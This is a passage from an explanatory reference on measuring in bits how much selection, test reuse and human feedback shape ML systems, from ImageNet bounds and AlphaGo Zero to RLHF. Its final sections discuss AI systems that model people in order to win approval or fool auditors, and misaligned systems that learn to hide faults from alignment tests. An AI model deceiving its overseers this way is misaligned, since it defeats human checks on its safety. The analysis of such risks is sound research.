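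### Rip van Winkle's Razor

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, get a more useful limit by counting the bits needed to describe the final model, instead of the number of models tested. At most 2ᵏ models have a description of k bits. Any one of them is very unlikely to score far better on the test than it deserves, and if k is small compared with N, probably none of them does. With high probability, the error is therefore at most

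c × √(k ÷ N)

where c is a small constant. The limit holds however many models the developers tried and discarded.

A short enough description is hard to find. ResNet-34, a residual network for image recognition, has about 20 million parameters, far too many for the formula to be useful. Its code is also unsuitable as a description, because it relies on software libraries that people wrote after the test set existed and may have used the test set to improve.

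Arora and Zhang therefore imagine a referee who, like Rip van Winkle, has been asleep for years. The referee is informed, meaning they know everything that was known when the test set was created, and unbiased, meaning they know nothing discovered since. The description length of a model is the fewest bits this referee would need to reproduce its result. The referee has the training data and can train a new network from random parameters, so the description doesn't need to include the millions of learned parameters. It only has to work for most random starting points.

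For ImageNet, the referee is assumed to know only what was known by 2012. Momentum was already a standard technique, so an instruction to train with momentum 0.9 needs no explanation. Batch normalisation has to be explained, because researchers invented it later and may have adopted it partly because it raised ImageNet scores.

Arora and Zhang count the bits as follows:

- English costs either 1 bit per character, which is roughly how unpredictable written English is, or 10 bits per word, which is enough to pick a word from a vocabulary of 875. Manuals for aircraft maintenance use a controlled vocabulary of that size.
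- An equation becomes a diagram of variables and operations joined by arrows. The diagram for batch normalisation has 12 points and 12 arrows. The arrows cost 60 bits and the labels 33, which Arora and Zhang round up to about 100 in total.
- A network becomes a chain of layers and blocks. Once the referee knows what a residual block is, the whole chain for the 152-layer ResNet-152 takes 86 bits.

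They also use two baselines. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, was developed on photographs from 2010, so the later test set may not have influenced its methods. The descriptions are shorter if the referee already knows AlexNet.

| Model | Referee knows AlexNet? | Coding of English | Description (bits) | Test error | Limit on true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Yes | Per character | 426 | 4.49% | 7.39% |
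| ResNet-152 | Yes | Per word | 556 | 4.49% | 7.89% |
| ResNet-152 | No | Per character | 729 | 4.49% | 8.49% |
| ResNet-152 | No | Per word | 1,032 | 4.49% | 9.49% |
| DenseNet-264 | Yes | Per character | 362 | 5.29% | 8.08% |
| DenseNet-264 | Yes | Per word | 454 | 5.29% | 8.47% |
| DenseNet-264 | No | Per character | 741 | 5.29% | 9.55% |
| DenseNet-264 | No | Per word | 980 | 5.29% | 10.35% |

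The error is the share of photographs for which the correct category is not among the model's five best guesses. The limits in the last column come from a more exact version of the formula:

true error ≤ test error + √(2 ln 2 × p(1 − p) × (k + log₂(C ÷ δ)) ÷ N)

Here p is the limit to be solved for, C is the longest description allowed (5,000 bits) and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong (5%). For ResNet-152, the formula adds between 2.9 and 5.0 percentage points to the test error. Years of reuse could therefore have made the network look somewhat better than it was, but could not account for most of its success.

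The count depends heavily on how the description is worded and encoded. In the slides for a talk, Arora describes ResNet-34 in 190 words and puts the description at about 2,500 bits, more than twice the highest figure for the much deeper ResNet-152. The extra layers add very few bits, since the description only has to include how many times to repeat a block.

### What the count includes and leaves out

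These few hundred bits are an upper limit on what the test set contributed, because they cover the whole recipe, including settings that developers copied from habit and would have chosen regardless of the scores. The correct labels of 50,000 photographs in 1,000 categories contain up to about 500,000 bits, and the recipe for ResNet-152 could hold at most 0.2% of that.

Arora and Zhang's method concerns how these 50,000 photographs happen to differ from others of the same kind. Human judgment about what belongs in each category mostly stays the same from one sample to the next. If people label every photograph of a certain fish "goldfish", they will do so in a new test set too. A design that suits their idea of a goldfish will do equally well on both sets, so no error will appear, even though information about people has passed into the system.

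The description length is still an upper bound on the information that entered through the recipe after 2012, including human preferences. But it does not count the 1.2 million labelled photographs in the training set or anything the referee already knew, including preferences that shaped image recognition before 2012.

### Checks with new test data

Several groups have measured the effect of reuse directly. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedures as closely as they could to build new test sets, with 10,000 photographs for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set.

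The pattern of these accuracy losses does not fit severe overuse of the old tests. Overuse should have hurt later models most, because their developers had more chance to adapt to the test, but later models lost the least. Each point of accuracy gained on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and each point on the old ImageNet test to about 1.1. The order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a method from before the era of deep networks lost 11.0 points, about as much as the best network's 10.7.

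Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were slightly harder. They asked paid workers whether each photograph belonged in its category, and built three versions of the new ImageNet test that differed in how often the workers said yes. On average, accuracy was 11.8 points below the original in the version with the lowest share of yes answers and 2.1 points above it in the version with the highest. The workers' judgments therefore had a large effect on the scores but much less on the ranking, which determines the model selected.

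*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points to a flaw in the version with the largest drop, which was meant to match the original level of agreement. Researchers can only estimate that level from a limited number of workers, so two sets with the same estimate may have different true levels. This is another reason not to blame the drop on reuse. However, the experiment can't rule out that reuse lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount.

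Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner test. It randomly divides each competition's test data into a public part, which produces scores during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. Both parts come from the same source, so a difference between the two scores should come from reuse of the public part or chance. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues checked 120 competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found little harm from reuse, although Dwork and colleagues had cited such competitions as clear evidence of it. Even with up to 35,000 submissions, the scores typically differed by less than one percentage point of accuracy. Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger gaps, but one had not been divided properly, three had a public or private part with only about 100 or 200 items, and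 one drew all its data from seven people.

The best submissions showed small signs of reuse. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, which had 24,532 submissions, the top tenth scored about one point higher on the public data than on the private data. The public data had 59,657 items and accuracy was around 55%, so the standard error was about 0.2 points. By Russo and Zou's inequality, an average gap of one point requires at least roughly 17 bits of information about chance features of the public sample. If reuse caused the whole gap, the submissions contained at least that much information, which is very little for so many scores.

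In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random configurations of one architecture, then compared the one that scored best on validation data with the one that scored best on test data. Choosing by the test data raised the average test score by between 0.1 and 2.8 points, usually less than the ordinary variation between runs. When they tuned all the models on the test data, the best model stayed the same on all five benchmarks, and the ranking changed on only two, where one pair of neighbouring models swapped places.

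Picking one of 30 configurations carries at most 4.9 bits, and no score influenced which configurations were tried next, so this was a mild test. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that manual tuning or Bayesian optimisation might do more damage. Tuning on ordinary validation data can also lead to overtuning, in which a search settles on settings that look better on that data but are worse on new data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found overtuning in about 40% of searches.

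### Benchmarks with many scores

*The Ladder* (2015) suggests that these results may be mild because people mostly react when a new model clearly beats the previous best. They ignore the small differences that contain most of the noise, so they learn little about the chance features of the test set.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection can fail when a benchmark has several criteria. Each way of weighting the criteria can produce a different best model, so submissions have many more chances to set a new best score. For a fixed number of criteria, the test set needed for k submissions grows like log k. If the number of criteria grows like log k, the test set has to grow like √k. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32.

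They also attacked four benchmarks for language models, each with five to ten tasks. The test items stayed hidden, so no model could have trained on them. The attacking program submitted thousands of random rules for choosing which of two existing models would answer each question, then used the feedback to combine the rules by majority vote. In one version, it got feedback only when a submission set a new record for the overall score. In the other, it saw the task scores of every submission that no earlier submission had equalled or beaten on all tasks.

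With overall records only, the combined rule came first on the reused test but not on fresh data in 49% of trials. The share rose to 95% with task scores. The 90th-percentile gap between reused and fresh scores was 4.1 points with overall records and 8.4 with task scores. These results come from a deliberate attack. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect. GT Sophy's automatic filter kept candidates by a similar rule, but its developers could always run new races instead of reusing a fixed test.

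### An estimate for AlphaGo Zero

Arora and Zhang's method can also give a rough figure for AlphaGo Zero. The estimate below is this reference's own calculation from the account by Silver and colleagues, not a published result. It is the number of bits a sleeping referee would need to build an equally strong program.

AlphaGo Zero had no fixed test set, so there is no obvious date for the referee to fall asleep. The calculation uses two. One referee has slept since the start of 2012, and has never heard of residual networks or batch normalisation. The other has slept since February 2016, and knows both of these as well as the first published version of AlphaGo. Each knows the rules of Go, tree search and learning by self-play. The description has three parts:

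- **Text.** About 150 words (990 characters) cover the input, the network, the search, the training rule, the evaluator and resignation. The 2016 referee already knows how AlphaGo combined a network with a search, and needs about 130 words (870 characters).
- **Settings.** There are 31 numbers, such as the 1,600 simulations per move and the 55% threshold. At 8 bits each, they cost 248 bits.
- **Newer ideas.** The 2012 referee also needs the search bonus formula (about 80 bits), batch normalisation (100) and a definition of a residual block (70 to 110).

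| Referee asleep since | 1 bit per character | 10 bits per word |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | 1,100 bits | 1,500 bits |
| Start of 2012 | 1,500 bits | 2,000 bits |

The range of 1,100 to 2,000 bits covers only these two choices, and different wording could easily change it by a few hundred bits. Some of the description may be unnecessary, such as the exact exploration constant and the evaluator, which AlphaZero did without. But nobody has tried to rebuild the program from these 150 words, and a team that did might need more.

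This figure is lower than the earlier ceiling of about 3,200 bits for the 40-day program because nearly all of those bits came from the evaluator's decisions, which the referee doesn't need to know. A new run would start from different random numbers and produce different checkpoints, and the evaluator would make new decisions about them. The referee needs only the rule, which takes about 100 to 160 bits to state. The ceiling therefore limits how much information selection could have put into one particular program, while the description length measures how much is needed to build another program as good.

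Very little of the description concerns how people play Go or what they like. Gao (2017) notes that AlphaGo Zero's input has 17 layers of board information, compared with 48 in the previous version. The 17 layers show only the recent positions of the stones and whose turn it is, which can be explained in a dozen words. A program with hand-made inputs based on Go concepts would need a longer description, and some of the extra bits would describe human knowledge of the game.

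The choice of date also determines how much human work the estimate leaves out. Programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search AlphaGo Zero uses, to Go in 2006, and early programs combined it with hand-made rules about good moves. Both referees know this history, so it adds nothing to the estimate. A referee who had slept since 2000 would also need an explanation of the search, which would raise the estimate even though the program had not changed.

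## How does selection compare with training directly on human data?

Selection could add at most about 3,200 bits to the 40-day AlphaGo Zero. Training on human games or human text can supply thousands or even billions of times as much. But the number of bits is a poor guide to how strongly people influence a system.

### Counting the bits in human data

The information in a recorded Go move is the number of bits a good predictor still needs to identify it. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, trained a network much like AlphaGo Zero's on about 73,000 professional games and measured its cross-entropy on games it had not seen. Cross-entropy here is the average of log(1/p), where p is the probability the network gave to the move the professional played. It was 1.388 per move, or 2.0 bits if the figure is in nats, as is usual.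 At about 200 moves per game, the training games contain roughly 29 million bits.

The original AlphaGo learned from a larger collection of games. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) describes it as 160,000 games of about 200 moves each from the online Go server KGS. At the same rate of two bits per move, that is about 64 million bits.

Both totals are rough. An untrained network cannot predict moves, and each move is a choice among up to 362 options, so the first examples carry as much as 8.5 bits each. The true totals could be up to about four times as large. But much of the information reflects chance, such as which of two equally good moves a player chose, and retaining it is of little use to a network.

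A person's choice between two video clips carries much less, at most one bit.

Text is at the other extreme. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they put at around 7 terabytes. That is 56 trillion bits, or about 3.7 bits per token, which is close to the 4 bits implied by the rule of thumb of one bit per character if a token is about four characters long.

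The model cannot store nearly that much. To measure how much networks can store, Morris and colleagues trained small ones on random strings. These have no patterns to learn, so a network can only predict them by memorising them. As the researchers added more strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

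Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier figure of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates about 0.8 using random labels. An 8-billion-parameter model could therefore store between 6 and 29 billion bits, at most about one two-thousandth of its training text. This is a long extrapolation, because the networks in Morris and colleagues' published table of capacities have at most 7 million parameters.

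| Source of information | Arithmetic | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of GT Sophy's final version | log₂ of 1,000 to 10,000 checkpoints | 10–13 |
| Recipe for the image network ResNet-152 | Length of its description | 430–1,030 |
| Human comparisons for a robot backflip | 900 answers × 1 bit | 900 |
| Evaluator and search settings of the 40-day AlphaGo Zero | 3,100 decisions + about 100 bits of settings | 3,200 |
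| Professional Go games | 73,000 games × 200 moves × 2.0 bits | 29 million |
| KGS Go games | 160,000 games × 200 moves × 2.0 bits | 64 million |
| Storage in an 8-billion-parameter language model | 8 billion × 0.8 to 3.6 bits | 6–29 billion |
| Text that the language model trained on | 15 trillion tokens × 3.7 bits | 56 trillion |

The KGS games contain about 20,000 times as many bits as selection could add to AlphaGo Zero. The table counts information about any subject, and even the human game records contain a great deal of information about Go that would be true if nobody had ever played it.

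### The same network trained on human games and by self-play

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero's 20-block network for three days on human games from KGS, which they describe as amateur games, and compared it with the same network after three days of self-play. They also tested the larger network from the 40-day run. The error in the last row of the table below is 0 for perfect predictions of the winner and 0.25 for a network that always predicts even odds.

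| Test | Human games, 3 days | Self-play, 3 days | Self-play, larger network, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves predicted, KGS games | 60.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Moves predicted, professional games | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting the winner, professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The human-trained network correctly predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. This comparison excludes KGS games because the self-play networks have no published results on them. The self-play network was better at predicting which professional would win. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the self-play network's measured error was lower.) The self-play program was also the stronger player, overtaking the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

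This experiment used the same network architecture with different data. AlphaGo Zero learned from 4.9 million games, far more than the KGS collection that the original AlphaGo used. It also learned from the move probabilities that its search produced, whereas a human record shows only the move played. Training on human data gave little weight to predicting winners, because the network would otherwise have memorised the results of particular games. The results therefore compare two complete training methods and do not show that a bit of human data is worth less than a bit of self-play data.

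In DeepMind's comparison, a network trained without human games still chose the professional's move about half the time, and training on human records added only 5.3 percentage points, which shows how much of human play follows from the game itself. Jacob and colleagues found a larger gap. Their human-trained network predicted 57.8% of professional moves, while three networks from the self-play program KataGo predicted about 35%, 43% and 43%. Their network was trained on professional games and DeepMind's on amateur games, which may explain part of the difference.

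Jacob and colleagues also report an experiment that shows what selection can do once a network has learned from people. They combined their human-trained network with a search like AlphaGo Zero's and tried five values of the exploration constant c:

| Value of c | Professional moves predicted | Games won against the network without search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 58.3% | 80.5% |
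| 2 | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 96.4% |

A developer who wanted the most human-like program would choose c = 2, and one who wanted the strongest would choose c = 0.5. Choosing one of five values carries at most 2.3 bits and changes the accuracy by up to 1.4 percentage points. Training on 29 million bits of professional games produced a lead of about 15 points over the best KataGo networks. The choice of c changes accuracy far more per bit, but only because the network already contained the human knowledge that c brings out or suppresses.

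### A backflip from 900 comparisons

An experiment with a simulated robot suggests that a few hundred bits of human judgment can have a large influence on a system. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught Hopper, a one-legged robot, to do a series of backflips and land upright each time. Nobody demonstrated a backflip or wrote a formula that rewarded one. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, answering 900 questions in less than an hour.

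The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The robot moves around in the simulation, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts its control network to earn more predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
3. A second network, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that agree with the person's answers.

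The predictor gives each moment of a clip a reward r. The probability that the person will prefer clip 1 to clip 2 is then

P(1 preferred) = exp(Σr₁) ÷ (exp(Σr₁) + exp(Σr₂))

where Σr₁ and Σr₂ are the total rewards of the two clips. This is the same idea as an Elo rating, with clips in place of players.

If every answer was a plain choice between two clips, the 900 answers carried at most 900 bits. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which would make 5% of the answers wrong. An answer with that error rate carries at most 0.71 bits, so the maximum falls to about 640 bits. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that the same robot learned a double backflip from 300 comparisons.

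These totals are well below the 3,200 bits that selection could add to AlphaGo Zero, but they were enough to determine what the robot does. The people only had to supply the goal, because the simulator determined how the robot would fall and the learning algorithm trained it, through practice, to rotate and land.

Choosing to use residual blocks, a one-bit decision, raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by over 600 Elo points. That decision was about how to win at Go, while the 900 comparisons recorded what people wanted to see.

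It doesn't follow that developers could have produced the backflip by selection. In the experiments with paid workers, each comparison took three to five seconds, and comparisons can influence the robot while it is still learning. By contrast, a batch of GT Sophy agents took 7 to 12 days to train. If each batch took ten days and a panel picked one of 1,000 checkpoints from it, the panel could convey about 10 bits per batch, and 900 bits would take two and a half years. With one yes-or-no verdict per batch, it would take almost 25 years.

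The timing of the answers also matters. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so rallies went on endlessly. The early clips had not shown this behaviour, so people had no chance to object to it. Adaptive selection lets people object to new behaviour as it appears, but picking once from a finished set of candidates does not.

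### How many bits does a reward carry?

The predictor gave the backflip robot a reward at every moment. Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning with a simpler reward, a pass or a fail at the end of each attempt. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes why this method's success is puzzling. A model trained on text can learn from every token, while reinforcement learning may give it a single number after hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 3.7 bits per token, 100,000 tokens of human text contain 370,000 bits, while a pass or fail on an attempt of that length conveys at most one bit.

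The limit of one bit applies to the average per attempt. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts, the success carries 20 bits, but the failures carry almost nothing, and the average is about 0.00002 bits. At one success in ten, the average is 0.47 bits, and it peaks at one bit when success and failure are equally likely. Researchers quoted in the blog post *sft v rl* (2025) point out that the limit comes from grading only whole attempts, so rewards for intermediate steps can carry more.

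Small amounts of this information can have large effects. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with about 7.6 billion parameters on 7,500 school mathematics problems. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained only 13 new numbers, which a fixed random rule turned into small adjustments throughout the network. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. The model made four attempts at each problem in each of three rounds, so the rewards could carry at most 90,000 bits, but the finished update could hold no more than 208 because each of the 13 numbers had 16 bits.

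Training the same 13 numbers on written solutions instead raised accuracy only to 83%. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that a reward indicates which features of an answer matter, whereas a model trained on written solutions must also learn their wording and other irrelevant details.

Part of the 15-point gain may have come from learning the expected answer format. In another set of tests by Morris and colleagues, which used a different prompt format, the untrained model solved 88.2% of such problems. Training 13 numbers raised its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, including harder ones, from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%, so the 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the full improvement. The developers chose the best of seven learning rates for each size of update, which adds at most 2.8 bits of selection to the 208 bits.

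Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compressed updates differently. They trained a large update by reward, then trained a much smaller one to imitate it, rounding each of the smaller update's numbers to one of five levels. The small updates kept 84–97% of the large ones' performance and were on average 14,796 times more compressible.

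Like Arora and Zhang's formula for image recognition, the formula that Zhu and colleagues use limits how far a score can mislead in terms of description length:

possible error ≈ √(C × ln 2 ÷ 2m)

Here C is the length of the update in bits and m is the number of training problems, which was 456,285 for mathematics. The method's reported penalty of 7–8 percentage points for three of its four subjects implies an update of several thousand bits, about as many as selection could add to AlphaGo Zero.

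The rewards in both experiments came from checking answers, so these bits contain information about the task. They are still relevant to human judgment because they show how much a small update can change a network that has already learned a lot. Morris and colleagues note that the model's original training may have included similar problems, in which case the 208 bits mostly helped it use what it had already learned.

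### Equal scores and different behaviour

Choosing between two systems can also have large effects when their scores give no reason to prefer either. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They found that such models can behave very differently in real use, and give examples from image recognition, language processing and medicine.

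Whoever chooses among models with equal scores decides how the system will behave in situations the score did not cover. If a share q of the candidates behaves in a certain way, choosing one that does takes log₂(1/q) bits of information. For example, if a set of racing agents all have the same lap times but only one in eight gives way at narrow corners, a panel that chooses an agent for giving way uses three bits, and every copy of that agent will give way too. Choosing one of about 1,000 candidates takes about ten bits, which could settle ten separate yes-or-no habits if the candidates include every combination.

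Even when training leaves an agent's behaviour underspecified, people's preferences may not determine it. If nobody checks how the agents behave at narrow corners, choosing one still determines that behaviour, but by accident. The same happens if developers simply keep the last checkpoint.

GT Sophy's developers noticed such a difference in how their agents started a race against people, and the test drivers' opinions determined which starter the program used.

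### Being shaped by a preference and having a model of people

A preference can shape a system without giving it any knowledge of people. A chair is shaped by how people sit, but nothing in it could predict whether someone will like a particular sofa. A preference has shaped an AI system if judges with different preferences would have ended up with a system that behaves differently. A system has a usable model of people if it can predict what they will do or approve of in new situations and use those predictions to decide how to act.

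The backflip experiment produced two kinds of network. Human comparisons shaped the control network, which moves the robot. The reward predictor models a person, though very narrowly, since it predicts only one group of researchers' judgments of short clips of one robot. The robot no longer needs the predictor after training. Selection by human judgment usually produces only the first kind of network. When GT Sophy's test drivers rejected an agent, their opinion affected which version was kept, but no part of the program learned to predict their judgments.

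One bit of human judgment can shape a system, as when someone chooses between two equally fast racing agents. A few hundred bits can shape it in many ways.

A model of people needs more, although it's hard to say how much. If questions about people's preferences were independent, 300 bits would be enough to answer 300 yes-or-no questions correctly, or about 565 with 90% accuracy. Real preferences follow patterns, so a short rule such as "don't ram other cars" can cover thousands of situations. At one bit per character, 300 bits can encode about 50 words of English, which could describe a good deal of racing etiquette.

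However, those 50 words are only useful to a reader who already understands them. "Don't be rude at the first corner" tells a human driver a lot, but it is meaningless to a network that has only ever seen track positions and speeds. A network without the human concepts behind those words needs a longer description of them, or has to learn them from examples.

Developers who want a model of how people play use far more data. The Maia chess networks predict the moves of players at particular skill levels, and Jacob and colleagues report that each was trained on roughly 10 million games. For the network that imitates mid-level players, they measured a cross-entropy of 1.476 nats, or about 2.1 bits, per move. At about 70 moves per game, counting both sides, the total is roughly 1.5 billion bits. The three networks predict 51–53% of the moves of the players they imitate, so they are usable models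 of people, but only of how people play chess.

These billions of bits probably overstate what such a model needs. Developers use as many games as they have, and much of the information in them is random. Self-play networks already predict around half of professional Go moves, so a fairly small correction might turn one into a good model of human players. Researchers could test this by training an update of a few hundred or a few thousand bits on human games, as others have done for mathematics. If it worked, the gap between shaping a Go program and giving it a model of human players would be much smaller than the size of the game collections suggests.

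For now, a few hundred bits of selection are enough to shape a self-play system in detail and perhaps to give it a crude rule about one kind of human verdict, but they are very unlikely to give it a general model of people. Language models, however, have already learned a great deal about people from text, so a few bits of selection could be enough to favour a version that uses this knowledge to win approval.

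## Is selecting on human judgment safer than training on it?

A system that has learned to win approval is hard to check, because people usually rely on their own approval to decide whether a system is safe. If developers have already trained or selected the system on that approval, further approval is weaker evidence that it is safe. The argument for selecting on approval rather than training on it is that selection weakens the final check less.

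### The argument for independent audits

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a very capable AI system designing a transport network for a new city. Its developers first test it on data about a made-up city, then on stranger data. The plans look sensible, and the system supports them with arguments and figures. The developers must then decide whether to trust it with the real city.

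Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends partly on whether the system has a model of people. They distinguish what people would want after careful reflection from the procedures people use to judge a plan, such as approving it after a short look. A system that can predict approval may produce plans that pass the procedure but aren't what people would want on reflection. This is a problem when it is easier to make a plan look good than to make it good. A system without a model of people can fool the people judging its plans only by accident, so their approval is better evidence that a plan is good.

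Kumar and Garrabrant concede that some of the problem remains in the outer loop. When auditors find a flaw, developers reject the plan, debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours versions whose flaws the auditors miss. But they consider this pressure weaker than the same pressure in training, which acts far more often. They compare a system with a human model to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. The higher the student's mark, the less it reveals about their knowledge of the subject.

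They also worry about programming errors. If a mistake reverses the sign of the goal, a system built to solve puzzles will presumably just fail to solve them, but one built to satisfy human preferences may work against those preferences. And a system with a good model of human psychology could use it to work out which mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook.

Kumar and Garrabrant did not measure any of this. The estimates for AlphaGo Zero support their view about the quantity of information, since selection could add far fewer bits to the system than a collection of human games contains. But a few bits can determine how a system behaves, so adding fewer bits does not by itself make selection safe.

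### What avoiding human models would give up

The main objection is that a system without human models is harder for people to supervise. Judging a system's reasoning as well as its results teaches it more about people, because no known standard of good reasoning is independent of human opinion. If developers judge only the results to limit what it learns, the system may reach them in ways that nobody has examined, so avoiding human models replaces one risk with another.

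Critics also argue that the task matters more than the source of the feedback. If a program gave exactly the same grades as a person, training would produce the same system. A system that designs transistors will learn mostly about transistors even if a person grades its designs, while one that sells things will learn about its customers even if a program grades it by sales.

Another objection is that a system with little information about what people want will be less useful, because it takes a lot of that information to pick out the desired behaviour from everything a system could do. Developers who insist on such systems may lose to competitors. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this difficulty, and add that even abstract puzzles contain a little information about the people who set them.

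Any system that passes an audit must contain some information about what people want, in the sense of mutual information, so some critics doubt that an audit can ever be independent. But a preference can shape a system without giving it a model of people that it could use to fool an auditor.

A newer argument for avoiding human models partly answers the worry about supervision. Overseers who can look inside a system may find it easier to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people than to tell honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones. If the task involves no people, any sign that the system is thinking about them is a warning. The argument depends on tools that can detect such thoughts, and it may not hold for a system so capable that it learns about people on its own to get more resources.

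### Rejecting failures and training against the test

A simple model debated by alignment researchers shows how selecting with a test can differ from training on it. Suppose developers have a list of ideas for building an aligned system, one that pursues the goals they intend, but only 10% of the ideas work. They also have a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned systems fail. But any misaligned system that fails would pass after a small change to its parameters, while remaining misaligned.

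In the first strategy, the developers penalise systems for failing the test during training. The inner loop can reduce the penalty by making a small change that hides the misalignment, which is easier than removing it. Almost every system then passes, but the share of them that are aligned may stay at 10%.

In the second strategy, the developers train without the test and apply it once at the end. If the system fails, they discard it and start again with another idea from the list. Of every 100 systems, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those also pass, so half of the systems that pass are aligned.

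The same difference appears in everyday tests. Someone who wants to give a prize to a French speaker could stop strangers and ask them to translate a sentence, and most of those who succeeded would speak French. If the organiser advertised the sentence and the size of the prize on a poster a street away, people would adapt to the same test by looking up the translation on their phones.

Since 18% of candidates pass, the filter applies log₂(1 ÷ 0.18), or about 2.5 bits of selection. Raising the aligned share from 10% to 50% accounts for only about 0.7 bits. Nearly all the rest comes from picking out the misaligned systems that the test misses. Even in this favourable case, the filter therefore selects for systems that fool the test, but it can only find those that already exist.

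The result follows from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (share of aligned systems that pass ÷ share of misaligned systems that pass)

In the example, the odds before the test are 10 to 90. The test multiplies them by 9, which makes them even. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

| Case | Aligned before the test | Aligned systems that pass | Misaligned systems that pass | Aligned after passing |
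|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Two independent tests | 10% | 81% | 1% | 90% |
| Few ideas work | 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| Few ideas work and the test is weak | 1% | 90% | 45% | 2% |
| Training on the test only hides faults | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Training on the test also aligns systems | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

### Where the model breaks down

The 50% figure assumes that each idea has its own independent chance of working. But the ideas may succeed or fail together, since the same people may have produced them all, and alignment may be easy enough that many of them work or so hard that none does. Suppose there is a 25% chance that alignment is easy and 40% of the ideas work, and a 75% chance that it is hard and none works. Each idea still has a 10% chance of working on average. But developers who keep trying until a system passes will end up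 with an aligned one only 21% of the time, because in the hard case they eventually accept a misaligned one. Repeated failures are evidence that alignment is hard. If five systems fail and the sixth passes, the chance that the sixth is aligned is about 12%, compared with 50% if the first one had passed.

The low base rates in the table illustrate a similar point. If 1% of systems are aligned and these are only twice as likely to pass as the others, filtering raises the share to about 2%. Selection can only choose among the candidates that developers produce, so it depends on how good their ideas are.

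Real developers also use earlier scores to decide what to try next, instead of drawing ideas blindly from a list, and they usually look for the highest score instead of accepting anything above a threshold. Suppose the developers in the example repair each system that fails instead of discarding it. If one repair in five removes the misalignment and the other four only hide it, about 26% of the finished systems will be aligned, instead of 50%. This is the debugging problem that Kumar and Garrabrant described. Although the developers never put the test into the training objective, their repairs had some of the same effect, more slowly.

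Discarding systems is also expensive. In the example, a company needs between five and six full training runs on average to get one system that passes. A company that can afford only two runs has a 67% chance that both systems will fail, and it may then be tempted to release one anyway.

Critics of the model add that developers should sometimes train on a test, even if doing so makes the test useless. In the last row of the table, if training on the test early, while a system's goals are still forming, raises the share of aligned systems to 60%, the developers do better than with the filter, even though every system now passes and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Training can also lower that share. A test that rewards a system for confessing few mistakes could favour a dishonest system over a mostly aligned one that admits its errors. Whether to train on a test therefore depends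 on how much training improves the candidates and how much it weakens the test, and neither is known for real alignment tests.

Developers may get more from a good test if they drop the ideas whose systems keep failing it, rather than drawing from the same list after each failure. However, this makes the search adaptive again.

### Selection and reinforcement learning on the same flawed reward

Nobody seems to have tested this directly by training many self-play systems, selecting some using human judgments, training others on the same judgments, and auditing them all. The closest evidence comes from language models, which, unlike self-play systems, learn from human data.

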